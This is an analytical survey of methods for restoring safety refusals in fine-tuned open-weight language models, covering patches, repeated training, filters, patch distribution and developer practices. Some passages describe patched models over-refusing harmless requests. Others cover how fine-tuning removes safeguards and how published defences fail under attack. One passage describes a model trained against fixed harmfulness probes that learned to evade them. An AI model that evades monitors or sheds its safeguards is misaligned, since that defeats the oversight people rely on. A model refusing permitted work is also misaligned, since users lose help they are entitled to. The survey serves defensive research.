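RESTA adds a stored safety correction to all of a fine-tune's weights. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, tested it on versions of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned for instructions in three languages, for code and for mathematics. As judged by GPT-4 alone, RESTA cut the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned by training only a small set of weights, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in fully fine-tuned models. Performance on the models' own tasks dropped by about 2.4% and 0.5% respectively. The researchers tested only one base model, with 7 billion weights, and acknowledge that they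 lacked the resources to test larger ones.

Such results are hard to compare. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeTune*, their software library for testing repairs, that there are more than thirty repair methods and that researchers typically try each one on their own fine-tunes with their own judge. Han and Takahashi ran the same tests on all three patches, using the eight small Llama models, most of which other people had fine-tuned.

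| Small Llama group | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tunes, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With the NICT patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

All three brought safety back above the base model's level, so gap recovery on safety exceeds 100% for each. But SafetyLock left the models close to useless, since they refused about 84% of the harmless requests and answered almost no general questions correctly. Zhu and colleagues probably missed this over-refusal because they tested with ordinary prompts, which few models would refuse, while the NICT benchmarks use harmless requests that sound dangerous. RESTA matched the NICT patch's average score and did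 better on over-refusal.

The comparison is useful but somewhat favours the NICT patch. Han and Takahashi measured their own signal with prompts from the same 15 benchmarks they used for scoring, though not the same prompts, while SafetyLock and RESTA relied on their authors' data. They also applied SafetyLock at one fixed strength to models an eighth the size of the smallest that Zhu and colleagues had tested, and a lower strength might have done less damage. I read the table as showing that SafetyLock's original results don't automatically carry over to other people's small models, and that RESTA and the NICT patch are about equally good.

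### Models that the patch did not help

Results for individual models varied widely around the group averages. One patched model gained 6.5 points on the four-score average, while seven of the 20 lost between 0.8 and 2.8 points. The seven have little in common. They include an instruction-following model, a cybersecurity assistant and a safety filter made by Nvidia, which was already more cautious than its base.

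The four coding models fared badly. Two gained 0.1 points on the average and the other two lost 2.0 and 2.8, though the patch only partly fitted the model that lost 2.8. Safety may still have improved in some of them while another score fell. But the firm in Chain A might discover the loss of safeguards, find the right patch and still get a model that was no better on balance.

The effect on uncensored models was smaller still. Four of the 20 models had been made with deliberately weakened refusals, and after patching, their averages changed by +2.0, +1.1, −0.8 and −2.3 points. These changes averaged zero, compared with a gain of 1.9 points for the other 16 models. Han and Takahashi observe that, in the larger groups, uncensored models and already cautious ones tend to change least. Hardly anyone in Chain B would want to load the patch, so the small effect matters mostly to a firm that has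 chosen an uncensored model for some other quality and wants to make it safe.

A bigger worry is that the patch works less well on larger models. At 27 billion weights, it raised the safety score by 5.6 points and the cyber misuse score by 3.1, but lowered general ability by 2.5 and the over-refusal score by 7.6, with the models accepting about a third of harmless requests instead of 41%. The overall average dropped slightly. At 8 billion weights, the average rose by only 0.6 points. The patch is therefore most attractive for very small models and least attractive for the size a business is more likely to offer customers.

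Some of the increase in over-refusal may be fixable. When Han and Takahashi measured the signal with a different set of harmless prompts, two of the problem models improved on over-refusal instead of getting worse, although one lost part of its safety gain. They found no shortcut for predicting which models would benefit, so each model has to be tested with and without the patch. A fine-tune's internal similarity to its base was a poor guide, and the model with the biggest gain resembled its base least.

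### How far to trust the scores

We can't estimate from this sample how common accidental loss is on Hugging Face. Han and Takahashi chose their models by hand from pages with good documentation, and they say their averages apply only to the study, not to the whole site. Poorly documented models could be better or worse. The coding model in Chain A might not have been shortlisted, because its maker wrote little about it.

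The base models are also a low standard for comparison. The small Llama base scored 55.8 on safety, so it complied with roughly 44% of the harmful requests before anyone fine-tuned it, and a patch that restores a fine-tune to that level does not make it safe. Its general ability score of 16.9 is even stranger, because one of the two benchmarks behind it consists of four-option questions, on which random guessing would earn about 25. Han and Takahashi accept that this score is weak evidence of the small models' abilities and rely more on the larger ones.

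The safety test may also miss accidental losses, because it hardly distinguished the uncensored models from their bases. In the small Llama group, the model whose maker had removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, and the uncensored model with 8 billion weights scored 3.8 points higher than its base. Sokhansanj, by contrast, found a gap of about 60 points between modified and unmodified models. Another possible explanation is that the removal worked badly in the few models that NICT chose.

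The models' instructions could be part of the explanation. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), which told it to refuse anything unsafe. This keeps the comparison fair, but a firm's chatbot may run with different instructions or none. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that such prompts change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. That would fit the NICT scores, in which even the base models refused more than half of the harmless requests. A fine-tune that looks adequate under a strict prompt may do worse without it.

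The most serious weakness is the judging. The three AI judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the answers. Most of the judgements had two possible labels, and three judges choosing at random would agree on 25% of those. The pair that agreed least did so 36.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Agreement below chance suggests that the judges applied different standards, with one calling an answer a refusal where another called it compliance. Some majority labels were plainly wrong. An answer that opened with an apology and a refusal counted as a successful attack, and in a few cases the label changed after patching even though the two answers opened almost identically.

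It makes a great difference which judge one believes. For the small Llama group, the majority vote gives a safety gain of 8.5 points. The largest judge alone gives 12.1, and each of the other two gives a loss of 0.1. For the small Qwen group, the majority's gain of 3.5 points becomes a loss of 22 under one judge and 3 under another. Only at 27 billion weights do all three judges see an improvement. (The single-judge figures leave out three of the small models, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.)

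Han and Takahashi acknowledge this and call their percentage points "directional". They had a fourth AI system check a sample of the majority labels. It agreed with 95% of them on general knowledge and 79% on one set of harmful requests, but only 53% on cyber misuse. They did not have people label any of the answers, which would have been the most useful check.

Judges can agree more often than the NICT judges did. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three models built for safety judgements agreed with a fourth on 85% to 91% of 467 answers to harmful requests. Those answers were different from the ones NICT used and may have been easier to judge. But two of the three NICT judges were small general-purpose models, and purpose-built ones would have been a natural choice.

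The over-refusal results are probably more reliable than the safety results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, compared two AI judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between their over-refusal scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation was only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline answers. The NICT data show the same pattern in the small Llama group, where all three judges found that the patch made over-refusal slightly worse. The evidence that the patch worsens over-refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves safety, at least for the small models.

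Random variation also makes these results less certain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned models and found that safety scores shifted, often substantially, when the researchers changed only the random seed used in training or the randomness of the model's replies. When Han and Takahashi left out one model at a time, the average gains moved by no more than about one point, so the averages don't depend on a single model. But this check doesn't show that repeating the whole exercise would give the same result, and many of the changes for individual models are only one or two points.

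Finally, Han and Takahashi tested only fixed lists of prompts. They did not try adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps rewording a request until the patched model complies, and they do not claim to protect against them. Research on a similar patch suggests that these attacks matter. In one test by Chhabra and colleagues, a medical fine-tune of Llama 2 refused every plainly worded harmful request, so an audit like NICT's might have passed it. But an automated search for wordings that defeat refusals succeeded 31% of the time. A simple version of their patch reduced this to 4%, which is encouraging, but they tested it on one model, and it is a different patch from Han and Takahashi's.

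### Who could apply the patch

Han and Takahashi imagine a library with one add-on for each family of base models. A deployer or an outside auditor would look up a fine-tune's family, load the matching file and decide whether to release the result. They would need access to the fine-tune's weights and knowledge of its base, but not the modifier's data or cooperation. That would shift some of the ability to restore safeguards down the chain. Seth and colleagues argue that the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in that developer's version and not in the base model. In Chain A that developer is the modifier, but a ready-made patch would let the firm act without waiting for the modifier.

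The patch is easy to load, but Han and Takahashi say that for any use with compliance requirements, a deployer should measure the model with and without it before release, at least on safety and preferably on all four scores. They regard loading the patch untested as a low-assurance option for low-stakes uses, or as a stopgap until an audit. Their advice seems right given how many models got worse, but it brings back most of the work that the patch was supposed to remove. A small firm would have to run thousands of prompts, find judges it can trust and decide how many extra refusals its customers will tolerate.

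The library does not exist yet either. Someone would have to measure the signal for each new model family and keep the files up to date. The original developers could do this with little effort, since they have the base models and know them best. Han and Takahashi plan to release their add-ons in stages, after a review for misuse, because someone could also use such add-ons against a model's safeguards.

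## Other ways to restore safeguards, and who would have to apply them

The NICT patch needs no further training. The more familiar way to repair a fine-tune is to train it again on harmful requests paired with refusals, until it refuses similar requests. This is the original safety training on a smaller scale, and as with any fine-tuning, the model may lose some of what it learned before, including the skill people wanted from it. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier repair of reasoning models that used more than 50,000 examples, took a lot of computing and clearly reduced the models' original abilities.

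Researchers claim that several newer methods achieve the same result with far fewer resources. The published scores are very good, but most come from models the researchers fine-tuned themselves, and at least one method did much worse when another team tried it.

### Repair with a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report fully restoring a fine-tune's safeguards by training it on one example. They collected 256 harmful requests and had Llama 2 write a refusal for each. An algorithm searched this pool for the example that would bring the fine-tune closest to the original model's behaviour on harmful requests while changing its behaviour on its own task as little as possible. The selected example was a general question about getting past security checks, with a two-sentence refusal. The researchers trained the fine-tune on this example ten times, which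 took a minute or two on a graphics processor.

They tested four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They also tested OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1, using ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many. The table gives the share of 330 harmful requests, compiled by Qi and colleagues, that three of the open models answered. Each cell gives the figures for the original model, the fine-tune and the repaired fine-tune.

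| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 1.5% → 18.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 34.5% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 27.0% → 9.7% |
| School mathematics | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0% | 23.6% → 29.4% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 98.5% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 98.8% → 10.0% |

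The first three rows show accidental loss, as in Chain A, and the last shows deliberate damage. The repair worked equally well on both, and performance on the three ordinary tasks fell by no more than 0.3 points. But "full recovery" only means a return to the original model's level. The repaired Mistral models still answered about one harmful request in six, because the original had answered almost one in four.

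Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by showing that training on different refusals pushes the weights in nearly the same direction, so one well-chosen example makes most of the correction. When they repaired a version of Llama 2 that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, training on a general refusal brought the rate down to zero, but training on a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. Adding more examples improved safety very little and made the models noticeably worse at their tasks.

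The main gap in this study is that it did not test for over-refusal. The researchers checked general knowledge, conversation and the models' own tasks, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is where SafetyLock failed in the NICT comparison. Over-refusal may be a problem here too, because in a related version of the method, too strong a correction made the model reject harmless requests. A security consultant might also have a good reason to ask a question that the repair teaches a model to refuse.

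### A patch trained in advance

*TRACE* (Li, He et al., 2026) prepares a patch before anyone has fine-tuned the base model. The method fine-tunes a copy of the model on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, so that its safeguards gradually fail. After each small step, it freezes the copy and trains the patch to restore refusals at that stage without worsening the answers to harmless tasks. The patch therefore learns to repair many degrees of damage. A patch trained only on the final, most damaged stage hardly worked. The preparation took about 21 minutes, and adding the patch to a finished fine-tune took less than half a second.

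TRACE was tested on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 9 billion, using 12 fine-tunes made for the test. Their training data was wholly or partly harmful. Without the patch, between 1% and 20% of the fine-tunes' replies to harmful requests were safe. With it, between 94% and 100% were safe, and accuracy on ordinary tasks changed by at most 1.7 points.

The same experiments tested the single-example repair, which did far worse than Zhang, He and colleagues had reported. Its safety rates ranged from 2% to 100%, and only two of the 12 models scored above 60%. In one model fine-tuned on harmless data, it also cut accuracy on database queries from 81% to 19%. RESTA, which did well in the NICT comparison, left most of the models trained only on harmful data with safety rates of 15% or below. Li, He and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better,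 and they used different test questions and a different judge. But the size of the gap suggests that the success of the single-example repair depends heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. The amount of harmful data probably doesn't explain the gap, since the repair worked for Zhang, He and colleagues with up to 1,000 harmful examples.

TRACE's results also depend on the judge. In the main test, at most 18% of the replies from models trained only on harmful data were safe before patching. A second judge scored such models as refusing 23% to 58% of requests before patching. Both judges rated the patched models as very safe, so the patch clearly improves safety, but the improvement may be smaller than the main result implies.

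The larger problem for Chain A is that the published safety scores cover only models trained on at least some harmful data. For models trained only on harmless data, Li, He and colleagues report task performance after patching, but not safety. A patch that can undo severe damage will probably undo mild damage too, but the study doesn't show this. They also didn't test borderline requests, and they leave both over-refusal and under-refusal to future work.

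### Accidental loss and other people's models

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, tested a repair for safeguards lost by accident. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on Dolly, the collection of harmless instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 answered from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 1.0%. The other two models recovered just as well. The repair also raised Llama's mathematics score from 72.4 to 78.1, slightly above the original model's.

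In a harder test, the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful reply, and the repaired model continued it 44.5% of the time. The original model did so 47.4% of the time, so the repair had restored the original safeguards, but those were already easy to get around. Their method also compares the safety-trained model with an earlier version that had no safety training, so it can help only where the developer has published both.

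Repair can also make a model less safe. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four models on harmful answers, using six fine-tuning methods, and then tried to realign two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with each of the same six methods. They put 1,900 harmful questions to the models and judged the replies by a majority vote of three AI judges, which matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 200 replies. Realignment usually made Llama safer where the damage was severe, but occasionally made it less safe where the damage was milder. Most of the attempts to damage Gemma had failed, and three of the six realignment methods then made it less safe.

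This matters for Chain A because accidental loss tends to leave most of the safeguards in place. The comparison is imperfect because every model in the study was trained on harmful data, and Zhang, Li and colleagues don't establish why the scores rose. One plausible reason is that the realignment data pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the better answer need not be a refusal. A model that already refuses almost all harmful requests might therefore learn from this data to engage more.

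The repairs also reduced usefulness unevenly. The method that restored the most safety, which learns from such pairs by comparing the answers instead of copying the better one, also reduced Llama's usefulness the most. In the worst case the study describes in detail, which used a different method and dataset, Llama's average over four ability tests fell from 77.5 to 55.8 because it became worse at following instructions. Gemma's scores hardly changed. When the researchers damaged and repaired one model five times in a row, its usefulness declined modestly and each repair left it a little less safe than the one before. A model on a hub that several people have modified in turn may be in a similar position.

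Unlike these four studies, the one by Li, Si and colleagues used other people's models from a hub, although these were well-known releases. They worked on four reasoning models, three of them from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a medical model based on Llama. All had accidentally become less safe through ordinary specialised training.

The researchers found that the safeguards were still present but that the new skill was suppressing them. Adding a safety reminder or sample refusals to the prompt cut one model's harmful answers from 33% to between 17% and 27%, but its mathematics score fell from 88% to between 75% and 81%. Disabling the parts of the network most specific to reasoning also restored refusals. Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains a small add-on so that the model's internal activity on harmful requests looks more like it does in this safer state. They report better safety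 with no loss of reasoning ability, and similar success with the medical model. This is the most encouraging evidence for Chain A, because the researchers had no control over how the models lost their safeguards. It also fits the NICT result that a signal from the base model can still work in a fine-tune.

### External filters

A deployer can use an external filter to block unsafe requests and replies. This leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps all its skills. The same filter can be used with almost any model, and the deployer doesn't need to know who fine-tuned the model or what it was based on. For a small firm, this is much easier than any of the repairs above.

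Choosing a filter still takes some care. *CorrectGuard* (2026) compared three open-weight filters, from IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI, and found that their accuracy differed substantially. Filters can also be good at one task and poor at another. In *UniGuard*'s (2026) tests, a filter designed for AI agents did best on records of agents at work but was weaker at applying written policies, while one designed for policies applied them well but failed on the agent records.

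Many chatbots look up documents and attach them to the user's question, which makes filtering harder. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that attaching harmless Wikipedia documents changed filters' verdicts on safe requests in about 14% of cases, and on unsafe requests about as often. The verdicts tended to shift towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but also let more harmful requests through. A firm that tests a filter on bare questions and then attaches its product manuals to every question may have much less protection than it thinks.

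Because filters are themselves language models, they can also fail by writing a helpful reply to a request instead of classifying it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts and checked for this failure.

Even a very good filter protects only a hosted service, where every request and reply passes through the firm's own computers. Someone who downloads the model can leave the filter out, even if the original developer publishes one with the weights. Safeguards in the weights come with the download, which is why losing them in a fine-tune matters so much.

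### Getting a fix to the people who run the model

The repair studies mostly assume a setting where getting someone to apply the repair is not a problem. Zhang, He and colleagues and Li, He and colleagues both consider a company that fine-tunes models for its customers on its own servers. Zhang, He and colleagues write that such providers "bear direct responsibility for the safety of model outputs". The company trains, repairs and serves the model, and the customer never receives the weights. Li, He and colleagues also require the company to keep the patch private. Zhang, Li and colleagues come closer to the situation on a hub, since they expect service providers to realign untrusted third-party models before using them, but this makes every provider responsible for its own copy.

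The work of restoring safeguards in community fine-tunes is divided among people who may never have been in contact, and old copies stay in use until someone replaces them. Open-source software has the same problem, and its developers have spent decades finding ways to deal with it. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used program, the maintainers fix the code and release a new version. A public catalogue gives the flaw a number and lists the affected versions. Distributors, such as the projects that put together versions of Linux, rebuild their packages and send them out, often to computers that install updates automatically.

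Models have some parts of this system but not others.

| Stage | Open-source software | Community fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Researchers and users report flaws to the maintainers | Researchers test small samples; few model pages mention safety at all |
| Warning others | Public catalogues list flaws and affected versions | No widely used catalogue of fine-tunes with weakened safeguards |
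| Making the fix | Maintainers release a corrected version | The modifier, a deployer or an outsider can repair a copy |
| Passing it on | Distributors rebuild their packages | Repackagers could convert the repaired model, but have no routine for it |
| Checking for exposure | Scanners compare installed components with the catalogue | Many pages name the base model, but there is no list to check it against |
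| Installing | Often automatic | Usually a decision to download another file or load a patch |

The missing catalogue would be hard to create because safeguards weaken by degrees, whereas a flawed piece of code is usually either present in a program or not. The NICT judges could not agree on whether a patch had made some groups of models safer. Anyone who wanted to issue warnings would first need a standard test and a threshold, to decide, for example, whether a coding model should get a warning if it scores 3 points below its base or only if it scores 13 points below. The base may also be unsafe, and a catalogue that compared each fine-tune only with its base would not flag a model that was never safe.

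Fixing a base model also doesn't fix the models already derived from it, because a fully fine-tuned model contains its own altered copy of all the weights. A safer new release from Meta does nothing for the thousands of models that people derived from the previous one. By contrast, when a developer corrects a shared software library, other programs can often use the corrected version without any change to their own code. The closest equivalent for models is a ready-made patch for each model family, like TRACE or the NICT add-on, but someone still has to test it on each fine-tune.

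Common software for loading models already fetches the latest version from a model's page unless the user has specified an older one. A modifier who replaced the faulty file under the same name would reach some users without their doing anything. Others would keep the old file, sometimes for good reason, because a firm that has tested one version doesn't want its product to change overnight. The largest repackagers convert so many models that they could also reach a lot of people by automatically rebuilding their versions after each repair.

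The biggest difference between security updates and safety patches is in what users want. Many companies are slow to install security updates even though the delay puts their own data at risk. Users have less reason to install a safety patch, because the danger may be to somebody else and the unpatched model refuses less.

### What repair could do in the two chains

In Chain A, repair is realistic. The modifier of the coding model is best placed to make it, since one corrected file on the original page would reach everyone who downloads the model afterwards. The training might take minutes. But nothing in the chain would alert the modifier to the lost safeguards unless a user complained.

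The firm with the chatbot can act alone. It could filter requests and replies straight away, then try a patch or a short retraining and compare the results with the unrepaired model. The comparison is essential because a repair could remove the technical answers the firm chose the model for, or even reduce the safety of a model that had lost only a little of it. If these measures worked, the customer who came to harm would probably have received a refusal. But other firms using the same coding model would be no safer unless the first firm told the modifier or published its repaired copy.

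In Chain B, the obstacle is not technical. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, describes retraining a Llama 3 model whose refusals had been removed. The researchers used detectors for signs of harmfulness in the model's internal activity, and trained the model to avoid setting them off. When the detectors were fixed, the model learned to evade them and kept giving harmful answers. When the researchers kept updating the detectors during training, harmful answers fell substantially, and the versions they selected kept at least 95% of the model's original usefulness.

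The retrained model rarely refused anything, but tended to reinterpret harmful requests as innocent ones. For example, it answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". A test that only checked for stock refusal phrases, like the one Lin and colleagues used, would have counted this answer as harmful. It was also harder to remove the model's safeguards again with the same kind of method.

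Someone could make the hobbyist's model fairly safe, but the repackager, the app maker and the user don't want that. Of the three, only the app maker could usefully add a filter, and only if the app sends requests through the app maker's own servers. If the compressed model runs on the user's phone, a determined user may be able to extract it. The user could also skip the app and download the hobbyist's original from the hub.

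## What original developers can do before and after release

Only the original developer can act before anyone else has a copy of the model. After release, the developer has little more power over a community fine-tune than any other user of the hub. Tse and colleagues wrote a framework about this loss of control for Concordia AI and Z.AI. They started with risk-management rules for advanced AI that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and identified which ones assume that the developer still controls the model.

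A company that runs its model as an online service can check who its customers are, restrict what they send and receive, and oversee where and how they use the model. It can do none of this for someone who has downloaded the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers have to do much of the work earlier, during training, and that hubs and deployers have to take over some of the rest.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

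The table lists the main tasks that Tse and colleagues set for developers, with the main weakness of each.

| Stage | What the developer should do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Filter out hazardous material; estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without safeguards | Filtering limits what the model knows, not what it is willing to answer |
| During training | Make the safeguards hard to remove; offer external filters | Determined people can get past both |
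| Before release | Try to remove the safeguards; give auditors full access; compare the model with others already available | Testing measures the danger but doesn't reduce it |
| At release | Widen access in stages; publish test results and documentation | Control ends once the weights are public |
| After release | Trace and monitor public derivatives; share warnings about misuse | Private copies are invisible, and nobody can recall them |

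These recommendations cover only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available. For models well below that level, Tse and colleagues consider simpler tests and self-regulation enough. The small models that NICT audited and many of the models that hobbyists fine-tune would almost certainly fall into this second group.

Developers then sort each model into one of three zones. They may publish the weights of a green-zone model only if the risk would remain acceptable with its safeguards removed. They should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or widen it gradually, and suspend the release of a red-zone model. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it and has to rely on others to limit the harm.

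The green-zone condition means that a developer can't count on refusals when it decides whether to publish. This makes sense for Chain B, where a hobbyist removes the refusals. But the framework's red lines concern large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass manipulation. In Chain A, the customer came to harm after a single bad answer, and a green-zone model can easily give such an answer.

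Tse and colleagues list accidental loss among the risks of open release, but they don't mention repairing fine-tunes in their section on mitigation. They recommend neither a ready-made patch nor a standard test that a modifier could run after training. Their closest recommendation is to publish external filters, which would at least give the firm in Chain A a starting point.

They also want modifiers, hosting services and deployers to set up internal checks, because the developer's checks don't come with the weights. But they treat responsibility for harmful modifications as an "open question", and suggest that transparency and outside scrutiny can partly make up for the lack of an answer. This gives every party something to do but doesn't require anyone to step in when another party does nothing. Z.AI's involvement may explain some of this caution, since a firmer answer could have placed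 obligations on its own releases.

One of those releases, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, is the framework's example of good practice. In August 2026, Z.AI let selected security partners test the model, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the company planned to hold the weights back for two weeks while it finished its safety evaluations and security work. The delay may have helped defenders prepare, but later tests reported by Stokel-Walker showed that it didn't make the refusals permanent.

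A developer could also stay longer at an intermediate stage before releasing the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can monitor use and withdraw access. It could also test and repair every fine-tune, which would solve most of the problem in Chain A. But customers couldn't run the model on their own computers, which is a major reason for choosing open weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending one.

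### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Safety training adds refusals but leaves the model's knowledge in place, so removing the refusals exposes that knowledge again. Developers can leave less to expose by filtering dangerous material out of the training text beforehand. Tse and colleagues call this filtering one of the most durable defences currently available.

Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Kyle O'Brien and others filtered material related to biological threats out of training data. Their sequence of filters took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimated that filtering makes models roughly ten times as resistant. The filters also discarded many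 harmless documents, but Tse and colleagues report that recent studies of filtering found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. It filtered the training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made that cut. After the researchers trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

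This is consistent with O'Brien's result, because a model trained on half of those datasets still learns a lot of biology, and the two OpenAI models may have differed in other ways. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work, depending on how developers do it, and complain that developers publish too little detail for precise comparisons.

Filtering also has limits that better execution wouldn't remove. O'Brien's models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper along with the question, and a chatbot that searches the web could find such documents itself. Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The developer also has to decide what to leave out before training begins, so if the filter misses something, the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch.

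For restoring safeguards, the most important limit of filtering training data is that it doesn't preserve refusals. Casper and colleagues report that filtering produces durable results for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. If the base model in Chain A had learned from filtered data, the coding model would still have answered the customer's question, though it might have known less about the subject. But a useful chatbot has to know about medicines and household chemicals, which can also hurt people.

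### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to protect its refusals. One approach is to simulate attacks during training. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, sees how the safeguards fail, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective. Other methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model (called unlearning) or disrupt the internal activity that harmful answers depend on.

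The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that the defences fail much sooner when other researchers attack them, with the best lasting only several hundred training steps. A step usually covers several examples, which may explain part of the gap. But outside researchers have overcome published defences, including ones designed specifically to resist removal. The defences that lasted longer usually reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

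Even much better resistance to fine-tuning might not achieve much. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, the US standards agency NIST (2026) found signs that the model resisted manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

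The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, which is somewhat reassuring, but they can still use a model that somebody else has modified and published. In Chain B, only the hobbyist has to succeed for the repackager, the app maker and the user to benefit, so a defence that stops 99 hobbyists out of 100 still leaves one uncensored model for everyone to download.

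The difficulty of removing safeguards seems to affect how many people try, since the supply of uncensored models grew much faster after a tool automated the process. Stronger defences might reverse some of that growth or delay the first uncensored version of a new model, which would give defenders more time.

These safeguards could be more valuable in Chain A, where the modifier isn't trying to remove anything. A safeguard that lasts several hundred steps under attack might last longer when someone trains the model on ordinary programming examples. But these resistance figures all come from hostile fine-tuning, so they don't show whether it would.

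### Testing what happens without the safeguards

Developers can't make refusals permanent, so they need to know what their models will do without them. In July 2026 Adam Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, proposed that every developer of a leading open-weight model should try to remove its own safeguards before release and publish the results. If the safeguards came off and the model was highly capable, the developer might need to control the release or not release the model at all.

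Hadley made the proposal alongside the results of a pilot benchmark. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with requests covering 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The testers asked no follow-up questions and did not try to get around refusals. The models refused outright 57% of the time, but about a third of responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary search would provide. When the testers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research, without changing the technical content, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

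Two of the 27 models were community builds without safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. This fits Sokhansanj's finding that uncensored models mostly do what their descriptions promise, but two models are a very small sample. Tech Against Terrorism also tested the ordinary versions of both, but Hadley gives no separate scores for them, so it isn't clear how much of the compliance was due to the missing safeguards.

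OpenAI published a safeguard-removal test for gpt-oss. Eleven months later, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published one. Before the model's release, Wallace and colleagues produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained this version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to imitate an attacker with expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

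On one test about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the human experts' score of about 20%, partly because it no longer refused and partly because of the extra training. Across all the biology tests, however, it generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. The extra training barely improved its hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might be slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. They probably overestimated the difference, because they didn't give those models the same training.

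According to OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the test. Although Hadley could reply that OpenAI measured how dangerous the model became, not how hard it was to remove the safeguards, OpenAI did what the proposal asked of developers by disclosing that it had tried to remove them and what it found.

Thinking Machines has since published a similar test. The company released its open-weight model Inkling in mid-July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026) and described the test about two weeks later. It trained versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what existing open-weight models offered. The account gives no scores for these versions, so readers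 cannot check the conclusion.

At least two developers have done what Hadley asked for, but Hadley was right that this is rare. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported a removal test. Six mentioned safety work on the training data, and none mentioned removal-resistant training or staged release. Some developers may have done more than they documented.

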